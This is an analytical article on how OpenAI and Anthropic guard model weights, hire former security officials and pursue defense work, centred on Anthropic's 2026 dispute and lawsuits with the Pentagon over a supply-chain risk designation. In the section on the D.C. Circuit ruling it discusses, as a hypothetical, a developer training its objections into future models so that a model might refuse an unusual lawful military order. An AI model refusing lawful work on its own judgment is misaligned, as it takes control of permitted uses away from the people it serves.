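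OpenAI also keeps some of its technology on computers with no internet connection. To break into one, a hacker in another country would need someone in the room or a way to get infected files onto it. These computers are inconvenient for researchers, who have to go to the machine and can't search the web, download a software package or use an AI assistant that runs elsewhere while they work on it. OpenAI can't keep the weights of its public models offline, because hundreds of millions of people use those models over the internet.

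OpenAI has a "deny-by-default" policy for connected computers, which may make an outside connection only if someone has explicitly authorized it. Many office networks instead let computers contact any outside address that is not on a blocklist. OpenAI's policy makes it harder for an intruder already in the network to send stolen files out, and an employee can't simply upload them to a private account. Anyone who needs a new tool or data source must ask and wait.

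These measures were poorly suited to addressing one of OpenAI's main complaints at the time. McKay reports that the company believed Chinese rivals were systematically stealing its advances. In January 2025, OpenAI had said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained its model partly on the answers of OpenAI's models. Anyone with an account can collect such answers, so fingerprint scanners do not prevent this.

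Futurism suggested that OpenAI might also have been worried about Meta, which was then hiring aggressively. Tenting can help a little by limiting what researchers know when they leave for a competitor, though it does not stop them from leaving.

### A conversation about an unreleased model

Suppose a researcher's training run for an unreleased model becomes unstable, and she remembers that a friend on another project fixed something similar last year. At a company without tents, she would walk over to his desk and ask him about it.

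OpenAI has not published its procedure for letting people into a project. Dataconomy reported that while the company was developing o1, only designated staff with explicit clearance for the project could discuss it in shared offices. Under such rules, an employee who wanted to describe a problem involving a model to a friend over lunch would probably first have to find out whether he had permission to know about the model, and could not discuss the problem with him without that permission.

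So she asks the project's lead to admit him. The lead might reasonably refuse, since an afternoon's help may not justify having one more person who knows how the model works. If the lead agrees, someone adds the friend to the list for the tented space and separately gives him access to the relevant code. They meet in a room inside the tent. If the code is on an offline machine, they have to sit at it together, and he can't send himself a file to look at later. Somebody should remove his access afterwards, which is easy to forget.

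A question that should take ten minutes to answer could easily take a day or two. But far fewer people know about the model, and there is a record of who learned what. If the method later turns up at a competitor, an investigator has a short list of people to talk to.

She could also take a shortcut and ask her friend in general terms what he does when a long training run becomes unstable. He might still help, but he would have to guess at the details, and she would have to decide for herself how much she could safely reveal. Or she might not ask at all. The effect of not asking is the hardest to measure, because nobody records conversations that never took place. OpenAI's job advertisement *Global Detection and Response Lead* describes protecting the company "without slowing progress", which is difficult for any system of tents to do.

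The friend might have been able to read what she was not allowed to tell him. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single shared repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones outside their own work, according to the people quoted by AsiaOne. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

OpenAI replies that the shared repository does not contain model weights, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it has also restricted access to sensitive work. The friend might therefore have found nothing useful. Still, a rule about who may talk in the cafeteria protects very little if the same people can look up the answer at their desks. Much of Sottiaux's project probably consists of closing such gaps.

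### What the job advertisements ask for

OpenAI's job advertisements show the skills it expects of people who investigate leaks and spying. The table compares its advertisements for an *Insider Risk Investigator* (early 2024) and a *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026).

| | Insider-risk investigator, 2024 | Senior global security investigator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Corporate security | Security |
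| Experience | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Fields | Insider threats, cybersecurity or similar | Counterintelligence, insider risk, forensics, cybersecurity, supply chains or similar |
| US security clearance | Not mentioned | Active, or willing and eligible to get one |
| Main work | Analyzing unusual activity and investigating it | Leading cases that last months and searching for undetected threats |
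| Contacts | Legal, personnel and other departments | The same, plus law enforcement when necessary |
| Base salary | $225,000 to $275,000 | $230,400 to $500,000 |

Several items on the 2026 list are familiar work for an FBI counterintelligence agent. OpenAI wants someone who can interview people, preserve evidence, follow a case for months and specialize in threats from particular states. For a related job using public information to research insider risk, OpenAI asked for an understanding of threats from foreign intelligence services.

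The senior investigator must also be able to write complex database queries without help, automate data handling and have expert knowledge of the main commercial security tools, which would rule out many former agents. OpenAI has also advertised for a security engineer to build systems that detect insider threats.

OpenAI accepts applicants who have a security clearance or are willing and eligible to get one, although Huxiu presented the clearance as a requirement. Many American citizens who have never worked for the government are eligible, so the clearance is a weaker sign of government recruitment than a strict requirement would be. A bank's fraud investigator with the right technical skills, for example, could apply.

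The pay figures also need correcting. Huxiu's range for 2024 started at $140,000, but the copy of the advertisement starts at $225,000. If the copy is right, the bottom of the range barely changed in two years and only the top rose sharply. The later job is also more senior, so the comparison is weak evidence that OpenAI is struggling to find people.

OpenAI raised its requirements in stages. A later version of the insider-risk listing, Khosla Ventures' *Insider Risk Investigator*, increased the minimum experience from three years to five. By February 17, 2026, OpenAI was advertising the senior post, about eight months before the listening device came to light. OpenAI therefore can't have created the job in response to the device, though Mahairas, who had arrived six months earlier, might have asked for it.

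In its 2024 advertisement, OpenAI described the post as part of its "commitment to the White House". In July 2023, it and six other AI companies had promised the Biden administration that they would invest in protection against insider threats, especially for unreleased model weights. OpenAI also had its own reasons to want that protection, so the hire served both the company and the government.

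Agents who leave the FBI also lose the power to arrest people and to ask a judge for a search warrant. As company investigators, they can search the company's own laptops and logs and question employees, with dismissal as the main threat if an employee refuses to answer. OpenAI has to go to the authorities for anything more. A former agent's experience helps then, because they know what evidence prosecutors can use and how to avoid spoiling it.

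### What the veterans brought with them

OpenAI has not said publicly who proposed which control. The dates rule out some people, and comparisons with other organizations show that few of the controls needed someone from an intelligence agency.

| Control | In use at OpenAI | Similar practice in government | Similar practice in business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tented projects | By 2024 | Secret programs with their own access lists | Apple's product teams |
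| Offline systems | By July 2025 | Classified networks | Offline storage of important encryption keys |
| Fingerprint entry | By July 2025 | Secure facilities | Data centers |
| Internet connections blocked by default | By July 2025 | Military networks | Card-payment systems |
| Turnstiles and separate visitor rooms | By November 2026 | Agency headquarters | Many large offices |

OpenAI was using tents for o1 before releasing the model in September 2024, so neither Stuckey nor Mahairas can have introduced them. The offline systems, fingerprint scanners and blocked connections were also in place before Mahairas joined. The FBI veterans who joined in 2023, Knight, or an engineer who had worked at Apple could have suggested any of these measures.

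OpenAI does not require government experience even for investigating leaks from its most secret programs. Its job listing for a *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* covers unreleased products, prototypes and confidential hardware, and offers a salary of $288,000 to $425,000. Suitable backgrounds include counterintelligence and classified programs, but also corporate security and secure manufacturing. The investigator would combine visitor logs, shipping records, purchasing data and records of who contacted whom, which is much the same work a phone maker needs when pictures of an unreleased model appear online.

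The veterans' most distinctive contribution is probably their judgment about people. Software can flag unusual behavior, but it is much worse at telling whether the employee responsible is preparing for a new project, looking for another job or working for a foreign government. Someone who has handled espionage cases should miss fewer spies and accuse fewer innocent staff. There is no public record of how often OpenAI's investigators make either mistake.

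Government experience is much harder to replace in another part of Mahairas's field. Corporate security at OpenAI includes "industrial security", the government's term for protecting classified information at private companies. OpenAI has advertised for someone to build and manage secure facilities for work with government partners (*Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC*). Its *Personnel Security Specialist* advertisement describes a team that makes sure employees have the clearances, briefings and government approvals they need for classified programs. Both jobs require detailed knowledge of federal rules, which people usually learn in government or at a defense contractor.

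This work protects secrets, many of which belong to the government, and OpenAI must do it to take on classified contracts. A former official on the corporate security team might therefore be protecting the model weights from spies or preparing a room in Washington where OpenAI's staff can work for the Pentagon.

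## Anthropic's intelligence advisers and its dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's best-known security veterans advise it from outside. On August 27, 2025, Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with eleven members. The table gives their main government experience, from Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*.

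| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA; Treasury under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the NSA; executive director of US Cyber Command |
| Christopher Fonzone | Top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence; senior Justice Department official |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense in the first Trump administration |
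| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, in the first Trump administration |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the same agency under Joe Biden; director of Sandia National Laboratories |
| Josh Hodges | National Security Council official in the first Trump administration; adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate leader Chuck Schumer |
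| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain; head of the think tank Center for a New American Security |
| Roy Blunt | Republican senator who sat on the Intelligence Committee |
| Jon Tester | Democratic senator who chaired the subcommittee on defense spending |

Only Cohen, Luber and Fonzone are listed as having held posts in the intelligence agencies. Blunt and Tester oversaw such agencies from Congress, so they are not security veterans in the sense used here. The council is also balanced by party, with five members who have mainly Republican ties and five who have mainly Democratic ones. Luber was a civil servant for 38 years.

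Fontaine has more formal influence than the council's other members because he also belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors.

### What the council is for

According to the announcement, the council would help the United States and its close allies keep a technological advantage. Members would help Anthropic find "high-impact applications" of AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. They would also strengthen the company's partnerships with government and support industry standards for responsible national security work.

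The list includes cybersecurity as something Claude could do for governments, but not protecting Anthropic's own systems. Luber would be an obvious person to ask about protecting model weights, since he took over the NSA's cybersecurity work from Rob Joyce, who went on to advise OpenAI. Anthropic may well ask him, but it did not give that as a reason for appointing him.

Reuters reported at the time that Anthropic wanted closer ties with Washington, and that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way for Anthropic to lock in its place in a wealthy market. The council's membership fits that description. Tester had overseen about $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending, and Shanahan knows Pentagon procurement and sits on the board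 of Leidos, a large defense contractor. Blunt is a director of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company.

The council is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's interest in government work than of its fear of spies.

### James Baker

In May 2026 Anthropic appointed James Baker as "strategist-in-residence". Baker ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 2015 to 2025. The office, founded in 1973, studies how technology, economics and social change might alter military competition over decades. According to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon's think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026), Baker leads analysis of how AI is affecting American institutions and competition with China.

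His job has little to do with security or sales. He told Defense One that people spend too little time on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, and that the greatest risk is to the long-term survival of present institutions. He also holds a fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations, according to CFR's *Jim Baker*.

The timing makes it hard to explain the appointment as an attempt to please the administration. The Pentagon had closed Baker's office in March 2025 and reopened a smaller version that October, and by May 2026 it was removing Anthropic's products from its systems. As a former Pentagon strategist, Baker might still have useful contacts there, but a company mainly seeking favor could have chosen someone closer to the people in charge.

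### The staff who watch for insiders

Anthropic has also recruited from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarizes. The company told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider threats. As with OpenAI's recruits from the CIA, it is unclear how many of these recruits there are or what they did before.

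These roles cover both vetting, which is supposed to keep the wrong person from being hired, and monitoring, which is used to find problems among current employees. Someone can pass a background check honestly and come under pressure from a foreign government three years later, perhaps through relatives who still live in that country.

Anthropic reported in its 2026 securities filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and it expects more of them. This is a concrete reason for the vetting. Because Anthropic was describing something that had happened, its statement is better evidence than a warning that it might happen. Companies list many remote risks in such filings, partly because investors can sue over a risk that was left out.

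In the best-known version of this fraud, North Korean technology workers use stolen American identities to get remote jobs, mostly for the salary. Such a worker would also have a company laptop and password. The employer has to establish that the person on the video call is the person on the passport, and that the same person later does the work. Checking the applicant's documents is not enough, because they may be genuine but belong to someone else.

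Anthropic expects all staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in one of its offices, according to its job listing *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)*. This ordinary office rule helps against impostors, who would eventually have to appear in person, but it doesn't stop a spy who applies under their own name.

Government work is another reason for these jobs. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company work on classified projects. Federal rules require companies with such a clearance to run an insider-threat program, so Anthropic would need people for this work even if there were no risk of someone stealing Claude's weights.

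### The terms Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed, based mostly on undisputed facts.

In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models "refuse less" when given classified material and are better at languages and intelligence documents. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In August, the month the council launched, the company agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

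Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (breaking into an adversary's computers). They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

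In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained its objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he objected mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he also argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

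The second argument is why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy Anthropic. For example, the NSA bought internet records without warrants. Analysts could read only a small part of them, but an AI model could search all of them and assemble a profile of each person. If the purchase is lawful and no statute forbids this analysis, an "all lawful uses" clause would allow it.

The Pentagon's position also has a clear logic, because Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions makes policy without being elected to do so. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He also called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable.

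Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defense, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

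### The designation

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier is a security risk, and it restricts the use of the supplier's products in government work. Congress had foreign sabotage in mind when it first gave the Pentagon the power to make such designations in 2010. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the use of a designation against Anthropic unprecedented.

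| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| February 27 | Donald Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the designation and bars military contractors from any business with the company |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
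| March 4 | Anthropic receives notice; Michael emails Amodei a new draft contract |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |

In his public statement, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and accused it of trying to strong-arm the military. Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and of wanting a veto over operations. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

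Michael gave the government's formal reasons in a four-page memorandum dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might drift as the company added new data. He also cited Anthropic's public statements during the talks as a sign of hostility.

Two of Michael's complaints concerned particular events. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer during an operation would probably not see it as one.

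He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the remark to Palantir and the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The record does not show what the executive asked. This matters because asking whether Claude was reliable enough for a raid is different from threatening to switch it off.

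Michael's email of March 4 is difficult to reconcile with his memorandum, because it reads more like a negotiator's message to a difficult supplier than to a suspected saboteur. He sent it to Amodei one day after Hegseth signed the designation, writing that "we are very close here" and that he hoped the new wording would work.

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth acted under two laws, and Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under one of them.

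| | The Pentagon's own procurement law | The 2018 supply-chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early decision | March 26: suspends the measures | April 8: refuses to suspend the designation |
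| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused section 3252. By then, the Pentagon had largely given up the claim that Anthropic could access its systems. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once it is deployed. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

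Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the department was free to choose another supplier. Lin found the wider measures illegal, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, but ruled for the government on a few points, including the claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

The D.C. Circuit considered broader wording and a different technical question. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon will need new versions. A company that objects to certain uses could train its objections into the next model, even if it cannot alter the current one.

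This is the strongest part of the government's case. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each model before putting it to use, but tests cover only the situations that testers think of, so a model could pass them all and still refuse an unusual order. However, the government never explained in the California record why such tests would miss the problem.

But the same applies to every AI developer. OpenAI and Google also shape their models through training, and either company could develop ethical objections. Anthropic differed because it announced its limits beforehand, which arguably gave the Pentagon more warning than it would get from a supplier that kept quiet. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, given the words around it. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to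 the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, shares part of that worry. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling and says it adds to contractors' uncertainty.

The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin pointed out that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and that Hegseth's announcement attacked Anthropic's rhetoric. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation.

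The majority and Lin were partly answering different questions. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its clearance, so the majority was probably right that this advocacy was not the cause. Lin was looking mainly at the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, and the government's own words are strong evidence that this criticism played a part. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press", which he would have had little reason to mention if the government had been worried only about the next version of Claude.

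Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon without relying on motive. He accepted that companies may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, but a much weaker reason to forbid a defense contractor to use Claude for non-military work.

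### Where the case stands

On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required.

The court had not decided by November 20. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicts that it will grant a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a win for Anthropic.

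Lin set aside the government-wide ban and the designation under the Pentagon's own law. But as of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law still stands, and it alone is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

The rest of the government has been less consistent. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and according to press reports the NSA began using it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was removing Anthropic's older models elsewhere at the same time. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist on September 3, after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi describes the administration as divided over the company.

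### Former officials on Anthropic's side

Many former heads of the security agencies supported Anthropic in court through amicus briefs, in which outsiders with an interest in a case offer the judges their views. Leon Panetta, who directed the CIA and then the Pentagon under Barack Obama, filed one on April 22 with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists separate briefs from former senior national security officials and from former secretaries of the armed services. Retired senior officers had joined a brief filed in March.

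The former national security officials conceded that the Pentagon had the right to buy from another company. In passages quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, they argued that Anthropic had an equal right to decide how to configure its products for lawful uses. They argued that the government could not punish the company for its beliefs about dangerous uses of AI, or threaten it into complying. They also called the designation "pretextual", according to MLex's *Former national security officials say Anthropic risk designation 'pretextual'*, meaning that the stated security concern was a cover for another motive.

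In October, Panetta and other former officials urged the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* summarizes one argument from that round of briefs, that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's global lead in AI.

Before the September ruling, the docket showed only one outside brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The imbalance is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who agree with the Pentagon can leave the argument to its lawyers, and former officials who dislike the present administration have an extra reason to sign. Panetta, for example, served Democratic presidents. Still, so many people with this background would probably not defend a company they thought might sabotage American forces.

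Panetta is not on Anthropic's advisory council, and his brief is not evidence of what the council thinks.

### A company that wanted the work

The council plays no role in the California court's account of the negotiations. Amodei handled the correspondence with Michael, and he and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, were among those who met Hegseth. The council's members may have urged Anthropic to hold firm or to give way, they may have disagreed with one another, or they may not have been consulted. Without evidence of their advice, there is no basis for crediting them with the refusal or assuming that Anthropic overruled them.

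The case does count against the simplest version of the claim about government alignment, that a company that takes on former officials will do what the government asks. Anthropic had a former acting defense secretary and a former CIA deputy director among its advisers when it refused a direct demand from the Pentagon. The refusal also put its business at risk. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts or fears about the designation, and it warned the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

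Anthropic has worked willingly with the security agencies. The company had spent a year and a half getting its clearance, built models for classified users and permitted offensive cyber operations. The dispute was over two prohibited uses. Anthropic wanted to keep working with the Pentagon, and even during the dispute it was negotiating to supply more of the department.

"The government" is also an ambiguous term here, because current and former officials were split. Anthropic defied the White House and the defense secretary while working with the NSA and winning support from a former CIA director. Its choices may be close to what the wider national security establishment wants, including people who held office under earlier presidents, even when they conflict with what current leaders want. The council would be more likely to bring Anthropic closer to that establishment than to current leaders,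 since its members had all left the executive branch or Congress.

The dispute also shows how much pressure a government can put on a company without having allies inside it. In one meeting, Hegseth threatened Anthropic's contracts, its customers and its control over its product. Other developers could see what Anthropic had lost by refusing, regardless of who sat on their own boards.

Anthropic has kept trying to manage the relationship. In August 2026 it appointed its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and head of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that his duties include relations with the US government.

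Anthropic has also advertised for a head of sales to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The listing is undated, but it uses the name Department of War for the Pentagon, which the administration adopted in September 2025, after the council's launch. The job pays $550,000 to $700,000 a year, including commission, more than OpenAI offers the investigator who looks for spies. Applicants need an active Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence, and Anthropic strongly prefers people with contacts across national security.

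## Dan Driscoll and OpenAI's defense business

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company removed those words that month without announcing the change, and a week later news reports revealed that it was working on software for the Pentagon. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) says that OpenAI still banned the use of its technology for weapons. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company had "a desire to pursue national security use cases", according to Claw Times, a site for people who build AI agents.

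Since then, OpenAI has hired former defense officials and signed defense agreements side by side.

| Date | People | Policy and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | | OpenAI drops its ban on military uses |
| February 2024 | Katrina Mulligan joins from the Pentagon | |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins the board | |
| August 2024 | Sasha Baker, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz join | Microsoft and Palantir team up to offer AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on classified government systems |
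| December 2024 | | Partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defense against drones |
| June 2025 | The Army commissions OpenAI's product head, Kevin Weil, as a reserve officer | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million |
| February 2026 | | Agreement to run OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks |
| March 2026 | | Amendment on domestic surveillance |
| June 2026 | Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, says he is joining | |
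| July 2026 | | Principles for government partnerships |
| November 2026 | Dan Driscoll joins | |

OpenAI lifted the ban before any of these people arrived, so they probably did not persuade it to take on military work. Mulligan started only a month later, which suggests that OpenAI was already recruiting her when it changed the rule. Most likely, its executives decided to seek this business and then looked for people who knew how to get it.

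### The officials behind the deals

Mulligan spent more than 15 years in the Defense and Justice Departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council staff. Her last government job was chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, Joe Biden's Army secretary and Driscoll's predecessor, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*. OpenAI therefore had someone who had worked in the Army secretary's office more than two years before it hired a former secretary. UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026) calls her the company's first head of national security policy and partnerships.

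Baker, who heads national security policy, had been acting under secretary of defense for policy, one of the most senior civilian jobs at the Pentagon. Before that she worked on strategic planning at the National Security Council and advised Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, according to Perry World House's *Sasha Baker*.

Dwyer and Schwartz came from the Commerce Department office that subsidizes American chip factories, where Schwartz led the national security division. Their experience could help OpenAI obtain chips as much as sell to the military. OpenAI also hired three people who are not security veterans. Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, former aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, have registered to lobby for it. Ball worked on AI policy at the White House science office under Donald Trump and now leads a team on AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI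 scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

*OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, counts more than a dozen hires with national security experience, from both parties. It attributes them to OpenAI's need for money, since the company spends far more than it earns and the American military is one of the richest customers in the world. That explanation is plausible if OpenAI is hoping for larger contracts in the future, but the contracts so far would not fill the gap. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year in June 2025, so even the full $200 million would have added little.

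These jobs deal with government customers and policy, and none involves guarding OpenAI's model weights. Government work and internal security overlap more in cybersecurity. OpenAI has advertised for someone to lead its government cyber work, which involves its security, sales, research and legal teams. A security veteran who works on the company's defenses may therefore spend part of the week helping a government agency with its own.

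Technology executives have also joined the military without leaving their companies. In June 2025, the Army made Weil a lieutenant colonel in a new reserve unit, along with executives from Meta and Palantir and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025) describes the aim as getting Silicon Valley expertise into the defense bureaucracy faster. MeriTalk reported that on July 1 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to look into conflicts of interest because the executives had kept their industry jobs. Driscoll was Army secretary at the time, though planning for the unit had begun before Trump returned to office.

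### From drones to classified networks

The partnership with Anduril combined OpenAI's models with Anduril's data on drone threats to help soldiers spot and stop hostile drones sooner. Most people would call that defensive. It also shows that a ban on weapons rules out little, because a model can help identify an enemy drone without being part of the gun that shoots it down.

On June 2, 2025, Mulligan said she was working on four projects, with the national laboratories, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the defense industry, according to The Washington Times (2025). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced the $200 million contract. It also grouped its existing government work, for customers such as NASA and the Treasury, under the name OpenAI for Government (Quartz, *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*). Mulligan leads the national security side of that unit. Her remarks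 are the clearest public link between one of the hires and specific deals, although they do not show what she contributed to the contract.

The February 27, 2026 agreement that let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks is separate from the $200 million contract, though some accounts treat them as one. Claw Times, for example, writes that OpenAI won $200 million within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, but that contract was already eight months old.

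OpenAI's move to replace Anthropic seems to have started when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, telephoned Sam Altman at least two days before those negotiations broke down. "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump," Michael recalled, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Altman asked what he could do for the country. In this account, Michael, a serving official, approached OpenAI's chief executive directly and did not need a former colleague to introduce them.

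OpenAI also lacked the security accreditation that the classified systems required. After two years of hiring former Pentagon officials, it was behind Anthropic in this respect. It got the agreement because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Mulligan and Baker may have mattered more after the offer was made, but the deal was concluded quickly. According to Goldman (2026), Altman announced the agreement only a few hours after telling a staff meeting that one was emerging.

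OpenAI said the agreement barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The company published only parts of the contract, so outsiders could not check whether other clauses weakened these limits.

On March 2, three days after the first version, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from using its models for domestic surveillance with commercially obtained data. Anthropic had been worried about this gap. Altman called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune. He also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services, The Information reported. That assurance does not cover the CIA or the FBI, which are outside the Pentagon.

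Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, helped Altman explain the Pentagon contract to worried OpenAI employees. She could tell them how the department interprets the clauses in such contracts, but she might also find its assurances easier to believe than a researcher would.

In April Baker said that defense agencies would need "appropriate human judgment" and a transformed workforce when they adopt advanced AI, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses 'appropriate human judgment' in AI* (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders decide what level is appropriate, so a person does not have to approve every strike. Baker's wording is closer to this standard than to a strict rule that a human must make each decision, though it may only reflect habits from her work in the Pentagon's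 policy office.

### Driscoll's new job

Driscoll, a former Army officer, became the 26th secretary of the Army on February 25, 2025. He oversaw nearly one million soldiers and more than 265,000 civilian staff, and for a time was also acting director of the ATF, the federal agency for firearms and explosives. His last full day as Army secretary was September 2, 2026. Two months later, on November 2, OpenAI announced that he would be its senior counselor for national security modernization.

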